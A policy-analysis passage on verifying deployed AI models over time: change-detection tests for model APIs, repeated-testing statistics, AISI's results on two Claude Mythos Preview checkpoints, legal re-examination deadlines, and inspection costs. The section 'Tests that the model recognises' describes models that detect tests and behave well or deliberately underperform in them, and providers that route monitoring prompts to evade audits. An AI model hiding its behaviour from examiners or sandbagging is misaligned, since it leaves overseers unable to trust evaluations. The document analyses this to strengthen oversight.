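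To find out whether 0.225 is large, the verifier pools the 20 replies, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and calculates S again. It does this 1,000 times. If the model has not changed, the real split should look like any of the random ones. If only four random splits give an S of 0.225 or more, the p-value is 0.004. This is below the threshold of 0.05, so the verifier concludes that something has changed.

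The researchers tried the test on 290 altered versions of five small models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.92 at telling altered versions from originals, compared with 0.67 for the method of Gao and colleagues. The test could often detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the older method. The $0.14 covers one request an hour, so a sample of ten takes ten hours to collect. Collecting a full new sample every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

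Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the output text. It searches for prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable. With the randomness setting at zero, a model normally repeats the same answer, but on these prompts it varies between two. Even a tiny change in the weights can make one token clearly more likely, and the model then stops giving the other answer.

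An answer can also disappear by chance. If the two tied answers are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same answer three times in a row 25% of the time, so three answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a change. With five such prompts, the chance that all of them appear to lose an answer is about one in 1,000. The method therefore uses five prompts with three answers each. It scored 0.90 on a similar set of altered models and would cost about $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best earlier text-only method scored 0.88 at a cost of $67.

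*DiFR* (2025) describes a further option for a verifier that holds the approved weights. For each prompt, the verifier takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from its own copy of the model, then ranks the service's answer among them by probability. If the models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread.

### How often deployed models change

Both teams also monitored live services. The 2025 study checked 189 endpoints hourly over more than four months, though not all of them for the whole period. It counted a change only when the statistic was large and far outside the endpoint's usual variation. The 2026 study checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. The last column of the table assumes that changes occur at random at the observed average rate.

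| Endpoints | Endpoint-years observed | Changes | Changes per endpoint-year | Chance of no change in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauvin and colleagues (2025), all providers | 42.8 | 37 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Fireworks only | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 | 33% |
| OpenAI only | 6.9 | 0 | 0 | At least 80% |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | 3.3 | 8 | 2.4 | 30% |

The OpenAI figure uses the rule of three. With no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.43 changes a year. The 2026 rate is also uncertain, because eight changes are compatible with a rate from about one to nearly five a year. The two samples also differed because the later study selected cheap endpoints. In the 2025 study, some endpoints changed several times and most did not change at all, so more of them probably stayed the same for six months than the table implies.

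At these rates, an annual examination would often describe a service that had since changed, though not necessarily in a way that matters for safety. Neither method can distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. The 2025 researchers asked some providers about suspected changes. Two said they could not share details, and two did not answer. In the 2026 study, a public changelog confirmed one of the eight. The provider Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters.

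### False alarms from repeated tests

A test that works well once can be useless as a weekly check. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 weeks is

1 − 0.95^52 = 93%

The average is 2.6 false alarms a year for each unchanged model. A verifier testing 1,000 models every week would get about 50 false alarms a week. At the 2025 study's rate of 0.86 changes per model a year, there would be about 17 real changes a week, so three-quarters of the alarms would be false even if the test caught every change.

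The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the yearly chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, each of 52 weekly tests uses a threshold of 0.05/52, or about 0.001. In the example with 1,000 models, false alarms drop to about one a week. Gao and colleagues used the same correction when they combined results from three sets of prompts. The correction makes each test less sensitive, so each weekly test needs about two and a half times as many answers to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same change. The verifier must also decide in advance how many tests it will run.

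*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a method called an e-process, which does not have that last restriction. The verifier keeps a running score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by a new factor after each observation. The verifier chooses the factors so that their average is at most 1 if the model has not changed. The chance that the score of an unchanged model ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however many times the verifier checks it.

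Suppose the approved model gives answer A to a certain prompt half the time, and the verifier wants to detect a rise to 80%. The verifier multiplies the score by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 after each A and by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 after each other answer. For an unchanged model, the factors average (1.6 + 0.4)/2 = 1. If the share of A answers has risen to 80%, the score tends to reach 20 after about 16 answers.

The score usually shrinks while nothing changes, so a change in the second year could take a long time to show. To limit this delay, the verifier can start a new score every quarter. With four scores a year, each needs a threshold of 80 to keep the combined chance of a false alarm at 5%.

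*Who Drifted* (2026) tested such methods on streams of answers graded by an AI model, to detect when the grader had changed. An ordinary test repeated without correction raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in the other. The e-process did so on 3% and detected 83% to 100% of each kind of change. A conventional detector, calibrated beforehand, also had few false alarms but detected one subtle change only 8% of the time in the first dataset and 40% in the second.

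These corrections account only for chance variation. If a provider moves a model to new servers and the answers shift slightly, the alarm is correct but may not justify a full examination, which costs far more than the test. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) suggest using the cheap test to trigger more thorough investigations. A verifier could first ask the developer for an explanation and a hash of the current weights, then repeat a small set of safety tests, and order a full examination only if the results had changed.

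### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview within a few weeks in 2026. The main test was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint had completed it in 6 of 10.

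Ten attempts with each checkpoint are too few to confirm the apparent doubling of the success rate. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine total successes by chance 18% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rate are 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the newer one. AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of confirming a real rise from 30% to 60%.

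In a second simulation, an attack on industrial control systems called "Cooling Tower", the first checkpoint could not complete the attack and the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. If the first checkpoint also had ten attempts, all three successes would go to the newer one by chance 11% of the time. The two simulations' combined results still fall short of the usual 5% standard. Counting the steps completed in each attempt would give more information from the same number of attempts, because a pass/fail count treats an attempt that stops at step 30 the same as one that stops at step 3.

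Some decisions don't require comparing the checkpoints. Three successes prove that the newer one can complete Cooling Tower, whatever the earlier one could do, and that is enough for a rule that depends on whether a model has an ability. Failures are much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. After ten failures in ten attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, and an attacker can make more than ten attempts.

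Both checkpoints had the same product name. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same success rate as the first checkpoint and half that of the newer one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics cited GPT-5.5's similar scores on several cyber benchmarks as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos’ capabilities. Such a comparison means little unless it names the checkpoint. AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates.

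### Why a result changes

A new test result can differ from an old one because the weights have changed, the settings or tools around them have changed, or the examiners have become better at testing.

| Cause | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Together AI redirected requests to a larger model | A hash of the weights, or a change test |
| New settings, tools or software | Modified standing instructions reached users of xAI's Grok three times in 2025 | A change test through the public service, but not a hash of the weights |
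| Better testing of the same weights | GPT-5.5 always solved a long task once AISI lifted a limit on tokens | Only a new examination |

Serious faults in the software surrounding a deployed model can go unnoticed. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected for weeks and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, according to the 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues.

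The wording of a prompt can affect a model's measured accuracy almost as much as a new version does. On the prime-number task, Chen and colleagues found that asking the March version of GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. This was a gain of 24 points with the same weights, compared with a difference of 33 points between the March and June versions. Results also depend on how much computing a model is allowed to use. AISI normally limits its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates their abilities. It allowed 100 million tokens on the network simulations, and results were still improving at that limit.

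To separate the causes, a verifier has to keep the old checkpoint, its settings and the old test. It can then run the old test on the new checkpoint and the new test on the old one. If the old checkpoint also scores higher on the new test, at least part of the rise comes from better testing. If an AI model grades the answers, the verifier also has to keep the old grader, because the grader can change while the tested system stays the same. *Who Drifted* addresses this case.

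Change tests cannot detect that examiners have learned to elicit more capability from a model, because its replies to the monitoring prompts stay the same. A schedule that relied on these tests alone could leave an unchanged model unexamined for years while outsiders found new ways to use it. A verifier therefore also needs a deadline for re-examination, like those set by some laws and company policies.

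### Tests that the model recognises

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. It might refuse a dangerous request from an examiner but grant the same request from an ordinary user, or deliberately underperform on a test of a dangerous skill. A pass is then a poor guide to how the model behaves in use.

A model that recognises some tests and behaves well in them is less likely to be caught, just as it would be if inspections were imperfect. Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer to 2% of requests of a certain kind. With 150 independent tests, an examiner has a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer. If the model recognises 80% of the tests and behaves well in those, the rate of forbidden answers in the tests falls to 0.4% and the chance of detection to 45%. After 150 clean tests, the examiner could normally conclude that the true rate was below 2%, but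 can now conclude only that it was below 10%. If the model recognises every test, further tests do not raise the chance of detection.

Providers can exploit recognisable tests too. A company that knows monitors send the letter "x" could route that prompt to the old model and everything else to a new one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists benchmark evasion among the attacks an audit must withstand, and Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite researchers who fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate another's fingerprint. Providers can also obstruct monitoring without deceiving anyone. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made single-token checks impossible there.

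Verifiers can make tests harder to recognise by writing new prompts for each round, modelling them on real requests and sending them from ordinary accounts at random times. They can also examine records of actual use, as Cankaya proposes for AI servers. The model then cannot single out the requests that will be examined, because verifiers choose them after it has answered. This requires access to customers' data or the sealed computers in Cankaya's design.

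## Laws and company policies that set re-examination dates

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois set deadlines for the developers of the most capable models. Most of these deadlines only require developers to review or update a document. Only the EU calls for a new assessment of a model after a fixed period, and only Illinois requires an outside audit every year. None of the four sets a schedule for visits by government inspectors.

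### The duties side by side

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) describes one way to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the act. Signatories report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models.

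California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law's main deadlines apply to "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds. Illinois imposes similar duties and adds a yearly audit, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

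All four rely on frameworks, in which companies describe how they assess and limit severe risks.

| Rule | What is examined | Date or trigger | Who examines | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, models | Each model's risks and safeguards | Before release; when the case for its safety weakens; every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
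| EU Code, framework | The developer's procedures and whether it follows them | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason for doubt | The developer | The AI Office receives the framework and its updates | As above |
| California, framework | The developer's procedures | Every year | The developer | The public, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
| California, models | Risks of a new or substantially modified model | At or before release | The developer, which must disclose the role of outsiders | The public, with redactions | As above |
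| California, internal use | Risks from the developer's own use of its models | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | As above |
| New York | The same three subjects | As in California, but the state must agree to any other schedule for internal use | The developer | The public; a state office for internal use | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
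| Illinois audit | Compliance with the framework rules | Every year from 2028 | An independent auditor that the developer hires | The act sets rules for reporting and publication | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Company frameworks | The models and procedures that the company names | Whatever the company writes | The company, with outsiders where it chooses | The public, with redactions | California and New York can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework |

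The Code has no penalties of its own. The EU maximum comes from Article 101 of the AI Act.

California and New York, the two states above whose full wording is public, do not penalize every breach of the duties they impose. California can fine a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement, not reporting an incident, or breaking its own framework, and New York's list is the same. Neither list includes skipping a yearly review. In California, if the review would have changed nothing, there is no new document to publish, so the attorney general would have to show that the framework itself promised the review. The law requires each framework to cover how the company revisits and updates it, so if a framework names a review date, the state can enforce it.

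The fines are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. Under the deterrence condition from timing theory, a developer that would save $2 million by neglecting a duty has reason to comply only if its chance of being fined is above 67%. For a repeat violation in New York, where the fine is $3 million, the chance must be above 40%. Reputational damage could add to the penalty, but only if the public learns of the violation.

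### New tests or a new document

Developers who follow the European Commission's Code run quick tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose in advance. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development or a new form of user access. The tests can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. If they raise concerns, the developer examines the model more closely.

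In a full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The analysis includes testing the model with methods that make it less likely that the developer will underestimate its abilities or that the model will deliberately underperform. The developer must complete a full assessment before release and whenever it has to update the model's report, which it must do at least every six months for its most capable models.

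Even then, the developer may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate instead of repeating every test. A six-monthly report could therefore consist mainly of old results and an argument that they still apply. This saves work when the argument is sound, but a verifier who wants new measurements has to check the date of each test, not just the date of the report.

Each report must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. Five samples show what a test looked like, but they are little help in checking the score. If a model gave a dangerous answer in 10% of test runs, five random samples would include none of those answers 59% of the time.

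Suppose a developer releases its most capable model on 1 February and wants to let it run code from 1 April. If the code-running tool materially changes what the model can do, the developer has to finish a new assessment and report before customers get the tool. The next six-month date, counted from the April report, is 1 October. If the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed by then, the Code requires no new report.

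The deadline for an update is looser after an unplanned event. After a serious incident, for example, the developer should update the report within "a reasonable amount of time", which the Code does not define in days. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluation methods, so a model that remains in use may go a month or more without a new result.

California and New York set a yearly duty concerning the developer's framework, but no date for repeating a model test. When a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of the assessments its framework calls for. The framework also sets out how the developer decides what counts as "substantially modified". For internal use, AGORA's text requires a summary of "any assessment" every three months. A developer that carried out no assessment in those months would seem to have nothing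 to summarise, unless its framework required an assessment.

### What a yearly examination can miss

If examinations follow only a fixed calendar, a developer can change a model the day after one and not be examined again until the next scheduled date. Even an honest developer's model may change between examinations, as monitoring of live services has shown. The abilities of the best available models also change much faster than most of these deadlines allow for.

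The research group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days over the full series since 2019. In May 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, based on tasks that models complete 80% of the time. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between yearly examinations.

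| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.0 times | 4.1 times | 17 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 196 days | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |

The eightfold figure could therefore be off by a factor of about two in either direction. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the most recent growth is especially hard to judge.

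These rates compare successive models. A model with fixed weights doesn't become eight times as capable after a year on the market, although new tools and more computing time can improve its results. The growth matters more for reviews of a company's procedures, because a framework that the company wrote when its best model could handle two-hour tasks may apply a year later to a model that can handle 16-hour tasks. Longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous, so the table gives a reason to check more often but doesn't show how much the risk has grown.

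Frequent re-examination also has drawbacks. A submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, objected to assessments of companies' adherence and adequacy every six months. It argued that they were not risk-based and would divert safety engineers to writing redundant documents, and it asked for reports on updates instead. The final Code sets a 12-month interval for this kind of assessment. The objection is strongest when nothing has changed, though confirming that still requires some kind of check.

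### What triggers can miss

A trigger prompts an examination when it is most useful. The European Commission's Code lists several triggers, including further training, access to additional tools, more computing time per answer, new uses, serious incidents and better evaluation methods. The last of these covers an unchanged model whose abilities examiners had underestimated.

Each developer must also state in its report the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold, and must update the report if one of them occurs. A developer might write, for instance, that its case depends on users being unable to bypass a certain filter. The AI Office then knows in advance what would call for a new examination and can watch for it.

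The developer is usually the first to learn of a change that could trigger a re-examination, and it has a reason to decide that the change was not material. Small changes can also add up. If nine successive updates each raise a model's success rate on a dangerous task by 8% of its previous value, the rate doubles, though no single update looks important. The remedy is to compare each version with the last fully assessed version rather than the one just before it.

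The Code follows roughly this principle when it exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The exempt model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable light tests, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The reference model must have either gone through the full process or been on the market before the Code was published. A developer therefore can't keep extending the exemption from one lightly tested model to the next. This safeguard is weaker for older reference models, which may never have had a full assessment under the Code.

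### Combining the two

A combined rule sets a maximum time between examinations and requires an earlier one if a specified event occurs. New York applies one to the disclosure statement in which large developers must name their owners and contacts. According to the New York State Senate's text, a developer must renew the statement every two years, when ownership of the model changes, or when the reported information changes materially, whichever comes first. The statement is only a registration form, but the same rule would work for examining a model.

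Suppose material changes are equally likely at any time, and a developer promptly reports four out of five of them. If the verifier conducts examinations only every six months, a change goes unexamined for three months on average. If it conducts them only in response to reports, reported changes wait only until examiners are available, but unreported ones may never be examined. If it does both, unreported changes wait three months on average and six at most. The average wait across all changes is then about 18 days, not counting the time reported changes wait for examiners.

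That calculation holds only if the schedule applies even when the developer reports no change. The EU's six-month rule lets a developer skip the report if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last one, and the developer decides whether they have. If the developer has missed a change or is hiding one, this exception removes the deadline that would have exposed it. The AI Office could limit the problem by requiring evidence for any claim of no change, such as hashes of the weights and settings together with a small set of repeated tests.

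The other two exceptions are easier to defend. A developer can skip the update if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, since the new model needs its own report. It can also skip the update for a model that is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

### Deadlines that a company writes for itself

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the frameworks in use in November 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was at version 2.2 (May 2025), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework at version 2 (April 2025), and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework at version 3.0 (September 2025).

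Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026, nine months after version 2.2. The new version is built around safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, the news site Semafor reported. By March, an auditor who had started in January with version 2.2 would have had to decide which version to check the company against.

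California's law requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so any re-examination date in it is binding. But the developer can change the framework, and AGORA's text of the law does not require the state's approval. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company that expects to miss a date can therefore postpone it beforehand. Outsiders will still see the change and the stated reason, which they would not if the policy were private.

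The European Commission's Code asks for a similar record, a changelog describing how and why the framework has changed. The yearly assessment it requires must also cover any times the company did not follow the framework, and why. The AI Office automatically receives only the framework and its updates, so it may have to request the assessment to learn of a lapse that did not lead to an update.

### Outside examiners

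Every deadline in the table except the Illinois audit falls on the developer. The Code requires outside evaluators to take part in a full assessment but allows exceptions, including for models that are similarly safe or safer. The developer chooses the evaluators and explains its choice in the report.

The Code also gives outsiders a way to test models between reports. For models without that exemption, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can't punish evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Because evaluators can choose their own dates, their tests could add some unpredictability to a schedule of fixed reporting dates. The developer still selects the evaluators, but must use criteria it has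 published.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's new requirement as independent safety audits of frontier models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it more narrowly, as a yearly audit of compliance with the act's framework requirements. On that reading, an auditor could, without retesting any model, find that a company had followed all its procedures. How much the audit reveals about a model will depend on what the company commits to in its framework.

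The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the auditor must be independent and experienced and must get access to all necessary materials. However, the developer hires the auditor. Pollution auditors in Gujarat, who were hired the same way, misreported their readings until researchers changed how the auditors were chosen and paid.

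According to DLA Piper, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that large developers hire for audits. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. An auditor whose licence the government can withdraw has some reason to report problems that its client would prefer to hide, although the client still pays for the audit.

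Frequent audits are less useful if the auditor can see only what the company chooses to show. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) addresses both frequency and access by proposing four AI Assurance Levels, which range from an audit of a system over a limited time to continuous verification that can withstand deception. The levels do not treat frequency as a separate setting, so an auditor who visits every month but can't detect falsified records would still fall short of the highest level.

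In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to be embedded in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. Evaluators working inside a company could learn of a model update as it happened, so they would depend less on the developer to report updates that trigger a re-examination. They would also be present between scheduled examinations.

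The pledges are voluntary, and the evaluators' constant presence may add little if a company can decide which meetings they attend, which models they test or when their contract ends. Either company could make its pledge more binding by writing it into its published framework, because California could then fine the company for breaking it. To judge whether the companies have kept their pledges, outsiders would need to know who the evaluators are, when they started work, and what they may publish without permission.

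### Thresholds and rules that age

A developer has a re-examination date only if the rules cover its model, which usually depends on training compute. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. A developer could therefore keep a model outside the rules by understating its training compute.

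A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a frontier run today would be a sixteenth the size of a frontier run in two years. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise this to 10^26 and review it periodically. A higher threshold would let examiners concentrate on fewer models, though better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

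From 2027, California's Department of Technology must assess each year whether the state's definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" need updating, though it can only recommend changes to the legislature. In the EU, a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* calls on the Commission to review the safety chapter regularly, for example every two years, so that developers can predict when the rules will change.

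### Which dates have moved, and which can be checked

The governor of New York signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment delayed enforcement until January 2027.

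Before Illinois's AI accountability bill became law, lawmakers pushed its effective date from 2027 to 2028, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. That delay seems to cover only some of the duties, because Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 for the law and 1 January 2028 for the audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* also starts the framework duty in 2028. No company can yet have a record of meeting or missing an audit date in Illinois.

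According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, from 2 August 2026 the European Commission could request information, demand access to models and order recalls. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. A developer that signed the Code and released its most capable model in autumn 2025 would already have reached a six-month re-examination date, unless one of the exceptions applied.

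Outsiders have no reliable way to find out whether a developer met its re-examination date. Developers send their reports to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. California exempts the quarterly summaries on internal use from its public records law, and New York has a similar exemption. No public record therefore shows whether developers have sent these documents on time. If a regulator reports no problems, every developer may have complied, or there may be a backlog of overdue reports. The audits of American export checks found such a backlog.

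Regulators could publish the dates of developers' reports without the contents. A table listing each developer's name, the report's due date, its arrival date and any exception claimed would reveal no trade secrets. New York's office could include this table in its yearly reports, which begin in January 2028 and may contain any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The narrower yearly report from California's emergency office covers safety incidents, so a late summary would not appear in it.

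## The costs and risks of inspecting compute and models

Nobody has run a rolling inspection schedule for AI compute, so real cost figures have to come from nuclear safeguards and export control, and any total for AI clusters is an estimate. Inspections also interrupt the inspected party's work and reduce its secrecy.

### What inspectorates spend

In 2023 the IAEA carried out 3,136 field verifications with a regular safeguards budget of €162 million and another €28 million from outside that budget. That comes to about €61,000 per verification, or €13,300 per day in the field. Most of the money goes on things other than the visits, including cameras, seals, satellite images and headquarters analysis, and only about a third of the 848 staff were inspectors. The same calculation with IAEA figures for 2018 gives about €52,000 per verification, not adjusted for inflation.

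An inspectorate can also receive less money than it budgeted for. According to the EU, nearly a third of the IAEA's regular contributions for 2025 (€124.2 million) was still unpaid when the agency presented that year's accounts. If a similar shortfall cut an inspectorate's visits from 160 to 107 a year across 400 clusters, the yearly chance of finding a single cluster in breach would fall from 40% to 27%.

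American end-use checks are far cheaper than IAEA verifications because they are much shorter. Where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no officer nearby, it sends two agents, who complete 25 to 30 checks in a week, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). At about $408,000 a year per enforcement post, the agents' time costs roughly $600 to $750 per check, before travel and preparation. Each check takes less than half a working day of one agent's time, while the average IAEA verification takes 4.6 days in the field. An agent can confirm in half a day that a buyer exists and has received a crate, but could hardly examine 300 chips in that time.

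Even at that price, BIS rarely conducts checks in some countries. These travelling teams have no budget line of their own, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that BIS checks countries outside the officers' regions only every two to three years. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS made five Russia-related checks in Armenia and none in Georgia. Exports to Armenia from four American chipmakers were nearly twelve times as high in 2023 as in 2021.

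Budget requests give a range of costs for an enforcement post. The lowest figure comes from *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The others come from testimony to Congress by Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) (Kessler 2026, in *FY27 BIS Budget*), the bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), and Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

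| Figure | Money | Posts | Per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS estimate for extra posts, 2022 | $18.4 million | 48 | $383,000 |
| Whole enforcement unit, fiscal 2026 | $122 million | 299 | $408,000 |
| Request for new posts, fiscal 2026 | $106 million | 226 | $469,000 |
| Request for new posts, fiscal 2027 | $152 million | 313 | $486,000 |

For fiscal 2027, Kessler asked for $301 million and 669 posts in all, with 65 officials overseas instead of 25. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Congress that fines would cover the cost of new agents. BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but a few large cases can make up most of such a total. One recent settlement, with Applied Materials, was for $252 million. An inspectorate that deterred violations would also collect very little in fines, and an international body could not count on being able to fine a state.

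Better data tools cost less than hiring agents, though they don't replace visits. CSIS estimated that $25 million a year for five years would modernise BIS's systems, and that relatively modest investments could make its analysts five to ten times as productive. It also expected those analysts to identify more firms as suspicious, each of which might need a visit.

### A budget for 400 clusters

The schedule of 40 visits a quarter amounts to 160 a year, and the average cluster is assumed to have 10,000 H100 chips. For each visit, three inspectors each spend two days on site, two travelling, and six preparing and writing up. That is 30 staff days a visit, so the schedule requires 22 full-time inspectors. A staff day costs $2,000, or $440,000 a year per post, which is within the BIS range. The other prices, including $2.50 an hour to rent an H100, are assumptions.

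| Item | Assumption | 160 visits a year | 320 visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 30 days a visit at $2,000 | $9.6 million | $19.2 million |
| Travel | Three trips a visit at $4,000 | $1.9 million | $3.8 million |
| Laboratory work | Two devices a visit at $5,000 | $1.6 million | $3.2 million |
| Chip downtime | 2,160 chips for four hours at $2.50 | $3.5 million | $6.9 million |
| Central office | Fixed | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
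| Total | | $21.6 million | $38.2 million |

Staff is the largest cost, at 44% of the total. Doubling the number of visits raises the total by 77%, because the central office costs the same either way. Under rotation, the extra $16.6 million raises the yearly chance of finding a single breach from 40% to 80%. If there are eight breaches, the extra spending adds almost nothing, because the smaller schedule already has a 98% chance of finding at least one.

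Inspectors can read serial numbers while the chips are running, but they may have to take a server out of service to probe it. Servers commonly hold eight H100s each, so probing a random sample of 300 chips could mean shutting down about 270 servers, which hold 2,160 chips. Picking 38 whole servers at random would stop only 304 chips. But if smugglers had replaced 1% of the servers with replicas, that sample would include a replica only 32% of the time, compared with 95% for 300 chips drawn individually.

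Downtime costs more than staff if a visit stops more than the sampled servers. When one training run occupies the whole cluster, removing a few servers can halt all 10,000 chips. A four-hour halt costs $100,000 a visit, or $16 million a year. If the inspectors have to freeze the cluster for both days on site, the downtime costs $1.2 million a visit, or $192 million a year, which is over 90% of a total of $210 million. Even that would cost the industry only about 0.2% of the roughly $88 billion a year it could earn by renting out all four million chips. The operator bears the cost of downtime unless the rules assign it to someone else, so an inspectorate that considers only its own budget has little reason to keep the freeze short.

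Combining inspections can save some travel costs. The IAEA tries to make fewer visits by pursuing several objectives in one inspection and by considering how close facilities are to one another. In the example, adding a second cluster to the same trip would save $24,000 in fares and travel days, but the first visit may warn the second cluster's operator.

For deployed models, change tests cost a few dollars a year at most, so their frequency hardly affects the budget. A full examination costs much more. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated network attacks. At an assumed average of $5 per million tokens, the 42 attempts needed to confirm a rise in success from 30% to 60% would cost up to $21,000 per checkpoint. Two examiners working for four weeks would cost $80,000. Tokens would cost more than the examiners only if the average price rose above about $19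 per million.

### What the inspected party exposes

An operator can estimate the rent it loses during a visit, but not what a leak would cost. If someone copies a model's weights, the developer cannot get the copy back. A cloud company also holds code and data belonging to customers who never agreed to an inspection. Visitors learn the building's layout and its guards' habits, which would help anyone planning theft or sabotage. Each visit also gives an impostor a chance to get in.

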